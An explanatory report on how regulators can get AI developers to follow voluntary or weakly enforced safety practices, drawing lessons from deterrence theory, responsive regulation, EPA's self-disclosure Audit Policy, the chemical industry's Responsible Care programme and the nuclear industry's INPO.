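# Getting AI developers to adopt safety practices that are voluntary or only partly enforced

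## Why firms follow rules that are optional or weakly enforced

Governments, researchers and the public expect companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to take safety measures such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents. Some are voluntary practices that a firm may adopt, promise to adopt or refuse, because no law requires them. Others are partly enforced rules, meaning legal duties where the authorities seldom detect violations, punish them lightly, or both. Either way, a regulator wants firms to do something costly and has little power to make them do it. Inspectors of mines, factories, farms and nursing homes have faced this problem for decades, and economists, lawyers and criminologists have studied which firms complied anyway, and why.

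Rules vary in how strongly they bind firms. A bare promise binds least, since a firm can drop it and suffer only some embarrassment. A signed code binds a little more if somebody can expel or expose a signatory that ignores it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out a scale of this sort for whole industries. It runs from self-regulation to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them, then to commands whose violation officials may punish, and finally to commands whose violation they must punish. A rule's place on the scale depends on more than its wording. A statute with a large fine and no inspectors works much like a promise. A voluntary scheme can bind quite tightly if the regulator holds a backstop, a binding power to use if voluntary action fails.

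### The arithmetic of deterrence

The simplest explanation of compliance is deterrence: a firm obeys because it expects disobedience to cost more. In symbols, the firm complies if

p × (F + L) > c

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a breach, F is the fine, L is whatever else the firm loses when that happens (customers, lawsuits, investors' confidence) and c is the cost of complying. Suppose compliance costs $10 million and the chance of punishment is 20%. Then F + L must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.2, or $50 million. If the other losses come to $30 million, the fine must exceed $20 million. Now halve the chance of punishment to 10%. F + L must exceed $100 million, and because the other losses have not grown, the necessary fine jumps from $20 million to $70 million.

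For a voluntary practice, F is zero, so the condition becomes p × L > c, where p is now the chance that customers, journalists or investors find out that the firm isn't following the practice. With the same figures, p would have to exceed one in three.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to India's data-protection law. In its example, a firm would spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance. If the firm doesn't comply, it has a 15% chance of a breach that is punished, with a maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The expected cost of defying the law is therefore 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of obeying it, and compliance pays at any probability above roughly 3%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That is plausible, but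 it depends on generous assumptions about the penalty. If the firm expects a tenth of the maximum fine and no reputational loss, compliance pays only if the probability exceeds 40%.

Firms also have options besides complying or refusing to comply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the European Union's AI Act, cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A firm facing high compliance costs and heavy penalties has reason to look for ways to avoid as much of the law as it can while still obeying the letter of it. Firms may also delay. Ayres and Braithwaite report a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a rational firm delays even when a static calculation favors compliance, because negotiating with the agency postpones the expense and may win concessions.

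### Duty and capacity

Firms comply more often than expected penalties alone would predict, which environmental economists call the Harrington paradox. Research on compliance therefore considers two factors besides expected cost. One is a sense of duty, which includes the belief that the rule-maker has a right to make the rule. The other is the capacity to comply, which is a precondition rather than a motive.

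The best-known test is Winter and May (2001), *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, which examined how Danish farmers responded to agricultural pollution rules. It separated calculated motives from normative ones (a felt obligation) and social ones (the good opinion of others). It found that normative and social motives together contributed as much to compliance as calculated ones, and that whether farmers knew the rules also played a critical part. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, reached a similar conclusion about American homebuilders and building codes, stressing good intentions and obligation alongside fear of the consequences. Neither group much resembles an AI company, but inspectors could check the compliance of both only occasionally.

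In Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, on which *Responsive Regulation* draws, profit-making homes frequently agreed to expensive changes after an inspection, even where the authorities never prosecuted. Managers explained that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because people tend to sound responsible in front of an inspector and a researcher, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that talk of responsibility quite often went with irresponsible conduct. Still, it is hard to explain by cost alone why a manager would agree to pay for anything when the legal risk is close to nil.

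Willing compliance is useful to an agency with few inspectors. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* argues that coercion works only in the short term, signals distrust and alienates people who might otherwise help with monitoring.

Threats and appeals to conscience don't help a team that doesn't know how to comply. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how AI practitioners handle fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of those studies found that even people formally responsible for this work often lacked the expertise to do it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then defended their model with the ones they had picked.

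### When a fine makes things worse

Threats or payments can weaken a person's or firm's own reasons to comply, such as a sense of duty. This effect is called crowding out. A widely cited study of it concerns parents who collected their children late.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child still waiting. For four weeks the researchers merely counted late pickups. They then picked six centres at random, and these posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17 the six centres withdrew the fine. Averaging the figures for each centre gives the following numbers of late pickups per centre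 per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Weak detection cannot explain this, because the parents knew the staff would notice every delay.

Gneezy and Rustichini gave two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, and parents may have feared that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. The notice of the fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In terms of the inequality above, F rose slightly while the parents' estimate of L fell by more. The second explanation is crowding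 out in the strict sense. Parents had thought of the waiting teacher as generous and had been reluctant to exploit her, but the fine turned her patience into a service they could buy as much of as they liked. This explanation accounts for the last four weeks only with an extra assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". The first does not need it, because parents who had learned that the centre was mild would simply have gone on believing it.

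The finding is less secure than its fame suggests. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues rebuilt the study as written scenarios for participants recruited online. The fine reduced the lateness that participants anticipated, and moral attitudes did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. The replication does not overturn the original, because what people expect to do in a scenario is weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa, but the original covered only ten centres in one part of the city. Gneezy and Rustichini also never claimed that fines in general backfire, and they accepted that a large enough fine would work. Regulators can draw a narrow lesson from the study, which is that a firm may infer from a small, fixed penalty how little it has to fear.

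### Persuade first, then escalate

A regulator usually cannot know in advance whether a firm is calculating, conscientious or a mix of both. Treating every firm as a cheat is expensive, insults the conscientious ones and encourages the rest to look for loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Relying on persuasion alone gives an advantage to firms willing to exploit it.

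Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation borrows from game theory. John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which either side can gain by cheating a cooperative partner, although both do better over time if neither cheats. Tit-for-tat does well in such games. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes the firm as soon as it cheats, and cooperates again when the firm does. In practice this means a pyramid of measures, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. If firms know that the harshest penalties are available, persuasion should be enough in most cases. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped to run American price controls in the Second World War: 20% of firms would obey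 any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey provided that the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. The estimate is an official's impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates the idea well. In a later summary, *Responsive Regulation*, John Braithwaite gives more weight to flexibility and listening than to the pyramid itself.

The main objection to responsive regulation is that it needs repeated contact and credible sanctions, and many regulators have neither. Ayres and Braithwaite accept much of this objection. If firm and regulator meet only once, a firm that cares only about profit will cheat when the regulator starts out cooperative. If the agency's only sanction is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air, it will hardly ever dare to use it, and the firm knows this. A regulator also cannot respond to cheating it does not detect.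 *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) adopts a list of five tasks for a responsive regulator from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: first detecting non-compliance, then developing a response, enforcing it, assessing whether it worked, and adjusting.

In AI, repeated contact should be easy because only a handful of companies are frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Detection is harder. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information about these systems. It recommends starting with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's own capacity. Tit-for-tat also lets each firm cheat once before anyone responds. That is tolerable for a missing form,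 but much less so for a breach that causes irreversible harm, which is seldom a worry with nursing homes.

### Who inside the company decides

Inspectors know that people within a firm can want different things, although both the deterrence inequality and Scholz's game treat the firm as one person with one set of interests. Braithwaite saw many encounters in which a coal mine's safety director or a nursing home's director of nursing took the inspector aside, explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed out the files that proved it. In such a case, an inspection works more by strengthening the manager's side of an existing argument with head office than by frightening the firm.

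AI companies have the same divisions. A product team earns credit for shipping on time, while safety staff may do their job best by delaying a release. Executives are responsible for growth and fundraising. Board members are responsible for the company's survival but depend on executives for much of their information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

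The people with formal authority tend to be those under the most commercial pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the documents in which developers describe how they will assess and limit severe risks. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, an internal safety group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made every final deployment decision and could accept any remaining risk. OpenAI scored 75% for the clarity of this procedure and zero for a management-level risk committee, which the framework did not mention.

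A penalty large enough to make compliance worthwhile for a firm may not sway the person who makes the decision. Compliance burdens this quarter's launch and the team responsible for it, whereas a fine, if one ever comes, falls on the company as a whole and perhaps on later managers. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Most of that evidence comes from interviews, largely with Americans and Europeans, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so it is better at showing that the complaint is common than at measuring an effect.

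### From signing up to safer results

The people who sign a commitment are seldom the people who carry it out, so it helps to distinguish three stages. Adoption means signing up to a practice, implementation means carrying it out, and the outcome is the resulting change in safety. For example, a developer adopts pre-release testing when it publishes a pledge, and implements the pledge when competent staff run the tests with enough time to act on the results. The outcome is good if fewer dangerous models reach the public, which also depends on whether the tests detect the danger.

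Companies often adopt principles or rules without fully putting them into practice. Early studies in Deng and colleagues' review described a "decoupling" of corporate AI principles from the daily work of technical teams. In finance, health care and human resources, where privacy or discrimination law already applied, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Studies since 2023 describe better practice, with established testing procedures, internal audits and, at some firms, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance review. Regulators can still mistake paperwork for progress. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but can encourage a box-ticking attitude.

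Even good data on outcomes can mislead, because firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme. Suppose 40 careful firms have two accidents a year each and 60 careless firms have six. A safety programme that has no effect attracts 30 of the careful firms, which already do most of what it requires, and ten of the careless ones, which want to look safe. Members then average three accidents a year and non-members 5.3. The organisers can truthfully say that members have 44% fewer accidents, although the programme prevented none. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. Selection can also make a useful programme look worthless, if firms with poor records join to deflect criticism.

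Random assignment removes this problem, and the Haifa study is credible despite its small size because the centres that had the fine were chosen at random. Regulators can seldom assign firms to a voluntary scheme this way, so researchers usually compare members with matched controls, which are firms outside the programme of similar size, industry and past record. Short and Toffel did this with American factories that reported their own environmental violations. But researchers can match firms only on what they can observe. Two factories may look identical in the data while one has a manager who takes safety more seriously, and that manager is probably the one who signs up.

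## Factories that reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency

Since January 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, has offered lower penalties to firms that find, report and fix their own violations. The pollution rules are binding, but looking for violations and reporting them are largely voluntary. EPA wanted firms to do more of both because it could not inspect them all. The notice that created this Audit Policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), cites limited government resources as the reason.

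### What the Audit Policy offered and required

An American environmental penalty has two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, which is what the firm saved by not complying. The other, the gravity-based part, punishes the firm and rises with the seriousness of the violation. Under the Audit Policy, a plant that met nine conditions paid no gravity-based penalty. A plant that met all but the one requiring a systematic search, such as a regular environmental audit, paid a quarter of that penalty. EPA could still collect the economic benefit in either case, so that a firm could not undercut law-abiding competitors by complying late.

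EPA also promised not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that met the conditions, unless its managers had concealed or condoned violations. Individual employees could still be prosecuted. The agency repeated an older promise not to routinely ask for audit reports, since a company that expects inspectors to read its audits may not commission any.

In return, the plant had to disclose the violation in writing within 10 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days in most cases and remedy any harm. It had to come forward before an inspection began, a citizen threatened to sue or a whistleblower reported the violation. It also had to agree in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence, which could include better auditing. This last promise is the most relevant to voluntary safety practices, because it concerned the plant's future conduct, which EPA could not easily check.

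EPA's policy excluded violations that had caused serious harm or might have presented an imminent danger, violations of an existing order or settlement, and repeats of the same violation at the same plant within three years. It also excluded emissions breaches detected by a plant's legally required monitoring equipment, because that discovery was not voluntary.

Under its Compliance Incentive Programs, EPA invited particular industries or groups of firms to audit themselves and disclose what they found, and warned that it would pursue those that did not. Other plants disclosed without any such warning. Because both groups made much the same promise, researchers could compare how well each group kept it.

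### What plants chose to confess

EPA had some reason to expect firms to respond. The 1995 notice cites a Price Waterhouse survey in which more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said that one reason they did so was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. Companies have an interest in saying that discounts would improve their behaviour, so the first figure is probably more informative. It also suggests that the prospect of inspection was already a strong motive for auditing before the Audit Policy existed.

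The policy attracted disclosures, and EPA cited them as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, questioned that claim by comparing the violations that firms disclosed with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor. They were more likely than those EPA found to involve reporting failures, such as a missing or late form, and less likely to involve emissions.

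One explanation is that the penalty rules gave firms reason to disclose trivial violations and keep quiet about serious ones. Suppose a plant has saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and would also face a $300,000 penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If an inspector catches it, the plant pays $500,000. If it discloses and meets all nine conditions, EPA waives the $300,000, but the plant may still have to pay the $200,000. A manager who cares only about money will therefore disclose only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 40%. The real threshold is higher, because a plant that discloses must also buy the filter, which it could avoid doing if it stayed silent and was never caught. Filing a form late saves the plant almost nothing, and EPA may waive the whole penalty when the economic benefit is insignificant, so disclosing a late form makes sense at almost any chance of detection.

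But the policy's exclusions would produce this pattern even if every firm were honest. The policy excluded violations that did serious harm and emissions violations that legally required monitors had detected. EPA kept reporting violations in because it thought excluding them would weaken the incentive to self-police. We can't infer from Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison how much firms were hiding, but it does show that the number of disclosures is a poor measure of success, because many late forms may matter less than a single broken filter.

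EPA had promised to study the policy's effectiveness within three years. Its only formal evaluation in the policy's first decade was a voluntary 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had disclosed violations. Most respondents liked the policy, which is unsurprising because it had just reduced their penalties.

### Whether plants kept their promises

A better test is whether plants that disclosed violations later obeyed the law more often. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, compared industrial facilities that had disclosed a violation and promised to police themselves with matched facilities that had not. The study covered 1993 to 2003, and all the facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The measure of success was a clean inspection, meaning the inspector found no violation.

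Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely than others to follow through on the same promise to police themselves. This is a problem for regulators who hope self-policing will reform bad performers, because better behaviour would do the most good at those plants. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and their evidence supports this conclusion.

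### Does watching help and threatening hurt?

Short and Toffel argue that firms keep a promise to police themselves partly because they think they ought to. They say surveillance reinforces this motive, while an explicit threat undermines it by leading firms to calculate rather than consider what is honest. This undermining is a form of crowding out, which may explain why a fine for lateness made parents in Haifa arrive later. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a direct threat turns self-regulation into a game of cat and mouse.

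In the same article, James Salzman, a law professor and former environmental manager at the consumer-goods company S.C. Johnson, said that a self-audit needs the support of senior management. He said managers are more likely to give it when the idea comes from inside the company than when a regulator forces it on them. This explanation is plausible, but it is one practitioner's opinion, and the inspection data cannot show who inside a plant supported the audits.

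The evidence that overt threats reduce compliance is weak. The article in the Review states that they do, but the firms it describes, which began to police themselves only after EPA threatened to punish them, failed to improve rather than got worse.

Selection could also explain the gap between threatened and unthreatened plants. Many of the plants that disclosed without a threat may have had a manager who already took compliance seriously. The threat probably brought in more reluctant plants, which disclosed to keep EPA away. The unthreatened plants would then do better even if the threat didn't damage anyone's motives. Matching cannot remove this selection effect.

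If threats crowd out good intentions, EPA should stop making them. But if they only draw in reluctant firms, EPA gets additional disclosures with little downside and should expect less from those firms. EPA could have tested which explanation is right by sending its warnings to randomly chosen plants, much as some workplace inspectors have chosen their targets at random.

The finding that monitoring helps is better supported, but deterrence can explain it without a theory about conscience. Frequent inspections raise the chance that the regulator catches a violation, and under simple deterrence that is enough to improve compliance. EPA could also impose sanctions on any plant it inspected. A plant that had received no specific threat could still face the full penalty if it broke its promise, and under the policy's terms it could not claim another discount for the same violation within three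 years. Short and Toffel compared a general risk of punishment with a warning aimed at particular firms. They did not observe any plants that EPA monitored but could not punish, so their results offer little support for monitoring without sanctions.

There are two further reasons to doubt the whole comparison between disclosers and controls. First, plants that disclosed tended to be larger, and researchers disagree about whether a recent inspection or enforcement action made disclosure more likely. If it did, some of the later improvement may have come from that earlier pressure rather than from the promise. Second, an inspector who knows that a plant has disclosed violations may trust it and look less hard, so a clean inspection may partly reflect weaker scrutiny.

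### Whether regulators should trust a confession

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a disclosure as a reliable sign that a firm polices itself, and shifted enforcement resources away from firms that had disclosed. They also found that these firms improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggested to them that the lighter treatment was deserved.

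A version of the study that Toffel and Short circulated in 2008 reported that abnormal events releasing toxic pollution declined at facilities that had committed to policing themselves. This helps with the worry that inspectors were too trusting, because an inspector's goodwill cannot prevent a toxic release. Fewer releases are also closer to the law's purpose than clean inspections are, since a plant can pass an inspection by keeping its paperwork in order.

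The 2008 version found strong evidence of this decline, and of lighter scrutiny, among facilities with clean past records, but not among those with more troubled histories. That fits the 2010 result on poor performers reasonably well, although the two studies share authors and cover the same policy, so neither independently confirms the other. A self-report seems to help a regulator predict how a plant will behave if the plant has a good record, but may help very little if it has a bad one.

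The two lines of research are in tension even with good plants. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected them heavily, but regulators responded to the promises by inspecting less. Some reduction is sensible, because an agency with few inspectors can then send them where they will find more violations. But a regulator that stops checking altogether removes one of the conditions under which self-policing worked. The research does not establish how far inspections can fall before plants start breaking their promises.

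### The Audit Policy since 2000

EPA revised the policy in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) and has kept most of the revised terms since. The revision gave plants 21 days instead of 10 to disclose a violation and clarified the rules for companies with several sites or newly acquired ones. Firms now file most civil disclosures through an online portal, which automatically issues an electronic notice of determination for the simpler category of disclosures, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures*. This saves staff time, but the agency learns less about a plant than it would by talking with its managers.

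EPA's enforcement approach has changed more than the text of the policy. In December 2025 the agency issued a memorandum on a "compliance first" approach to civil enforcement. According to Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026), the memorandum tells staff to begin each inspection or investigation by asking how to achieve compliance quickly and cheaply, and formal enforcement is no longer the default response. The article warns firms not to assume that the risk of enforcement has gone. Lawyers have nonetheless presented the change as an opportunity, and Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* encourages companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while the approach lasts.

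*The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reports that EPA has retreated from its role in protecting clean air and water, and that critics fear lasting damage to public health. Starting with persuasion is consistent with responsive regulation, but the theory also requires a credible threat of tougher enforcement. Firms that come to expect neither inspections nor fines have little reason to disclose violations in exchange for a reduced fine. Short and Toffel's results suggest that plants that still disclosed would also be less likely to keep their promises.

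## Chemical makers and nuclear operators that policed their own members

Chemical makers and nuclear operators wrote their own safety rules, which went beyond the law, and set up industry bodies to apply them. In EPA's bargain with polluters, by contrast, the agency wrote the terms and could inspect any plant that accepted them. American chemical makers created a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. INPO has a much better reputation, but researchers know far more about what Responsible Care changed.

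### Firms that share a reputation

After Bhopal, chemical companies that had never had a serious accident also lost the public's trust. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careless firm could therefore bring stricter laws on its careful competitors, so they had a reason to care how it ran its plants.

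Trade associations normally lobby for their members and leave it to the state to discipline them. Jennifer Nash observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Even there, each firm would prefer the others to pay for the clean-up. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding alongside adverse selection, where poor performers join to look respectable, and moral hazard, where members formally adopt a code but do too little to carry it out.

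Some companies have so much at stake that they will act even if others free-ride. King and Lenox found that large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were the most likely to join Responsible Care. But firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join.

### What Responsible Care required

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers.

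These practices specified actions for firms to take but no results they had to achieve. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste and releases, and each firm set its own target. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This restraint is partly explained by antitrust law, which limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

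In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, tested the programme by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014). Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of those called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

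### Whether members polluted less

American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public inventory. King and Lenox used it to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. A plant's total would still depend heavily on its size and products. For each branch of the industry and each year, they therefore estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size, E\*, and compared this with the plant's actual emissions, E:

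relative emissions = E − E\*

They put these differences on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's plants. A firm with a positive score was dirtier than its peers, and a firm whose score fell from one year to the next had improved.

Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in annual improvement, which is small but statistically significant. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any lasting differences between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on a small number of firms, because membership in their sample grew only from 130 firms to 160 and most members never changed status. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that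 it slowed it down.

They also compared emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990 the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about two. One possible reason is that campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to firms outside the programme. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions even if Responsible Care had caused none of them.

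An early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* criticised King and Lenox for not correcting for selection effects in their main comparison and for relying on figures for yearly changes in output that plants reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to address selection. An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other influence on its pollution. Suppose local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana, and researchers can compare it with similar plants whose owners stayed out. The comparison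 fails if Dow responds to the pressure by developing cleaner equipment and installing it at both sites. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of such a problem in their tests, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

Their published estimate covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners joined the programme had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Average pollution fell by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of reductions. The earlier version, which used fewer plants and a different measure of pollution, mostly found no significant effect, though some calculations showed increases of 7% to 9%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme led the average member to cut its pollution.

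### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which examined 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law already obliged it to cut. The pollution code therefore cost such a firm little extra, and the publicity gave it a reason to join. Equipment that captures fumes does little to stop a worker falling or a vessel exploding, so this share should not affect accidents directly.

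They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead paired member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66. The figures that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran presented in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show how heavily the larger estimate depends on their statistical model:

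| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All serious accidents | Only those involving chemical processes or rules related to the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member plants, recorded | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Member plants, recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Member plants in the programme, model's estimate | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| The same plants outside the programme, model's estimate | 4.31 | 6.70 |

Member plants had more accidents than non-members. The programme looks successful because the model implies that members would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. That is possible if dangerous firms were more eager to join. But the accidents in the right-hand column are a subset of those in the middle one, so their rate without the programme cannot be higher, yet the estimates are 6.70 for the subset and 4.31 for all accidents. The estimates are also significant only at the 10% level,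 a lenient standard, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, but 0.66 is a safer figure to quote than 2.99. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that non-members caught up.

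### Why the two results can both be true

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to firms having stronger reasons to prevent accidents than to cut toxic releases. An accident exposes the firm to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, and workers have an obvious interest in helping them. Cutting toxic releases often requires buying new equipment or redesigning a process, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the inventory.

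Many safety measures probably already saved firms almost as much in expected losses as they cost. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign reports and plants to audit their own safety, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading firms pressed laggards to follow the codes. These requirements and peer pressure could persuade a firm to adopt a measure that nearly paid for itself, but they were much less likely to persuade it to buy expensive pollution controls that no law required.

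Cost explains why members did not cut pollution, but not why their plants would pollute more than equivalent non-member plants. King and Lenox suggest that belonging to Responsible Care made firms look much alike, so campaigners and neighbours found it harder to pick out the worst polluters and put less pressure on them. A fatal explosion is much harder to conceal this way. The contrast between the pollution and accident findings may also be partly an artefact, since the two studies used different instruments and accidents are so rare that any estimate is shaky.

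The programme may still have benefited its founders. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and that this effect shrank once the firms had a self-regulatory body. Memories of Bhopal were fading over the same years, which may explain part of the decline. But if the programme did protect the industry's reputation without reducing pollution, it removed one of its members' main reasons to pollute less.

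### Adding outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions and "informed outsiders" to check on members. The association moved partly in this direction in 2002, when it approved a requirement that an independent body certify each member's management system. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate and had to renew it every three years.

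Researchers could compare members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) did this for emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

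Two studies of different outcomes did not find the improvement that reformers had expected from certification. This does not prove that certification had no effect, particularly on rare events. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King's article for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That research may have changed the programme's rules, but the later studies give little sign that the new rules made a difference at plants.

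A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether members' management systems implemented the codes, and the codes never specified an outcome. A firm can have a well-documented procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones.

### How the nuclear institute puts pressure on operators

No law created INPO, and the operators pay for it, but it sends people into their plants. In a presentation published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Wallace describes intrusive evaluations of how a plant performs. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Its own experienced staff evaluate plants with people from other nuclear companies. A visiting control-room supervisor knows what a well-run shift looks like and is hard to fool with paperwork. The team also asks for more than legal compliance, because INPO's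 stated aim is excellence.

INPO then gives the plant a confidential numerical grade and briefs the company's chief executive, so its criticism goes beyond the plant manager directly to the person who controls the money. Retired admiral James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists tough language, grades and follow-up among the things that hold operators to account.

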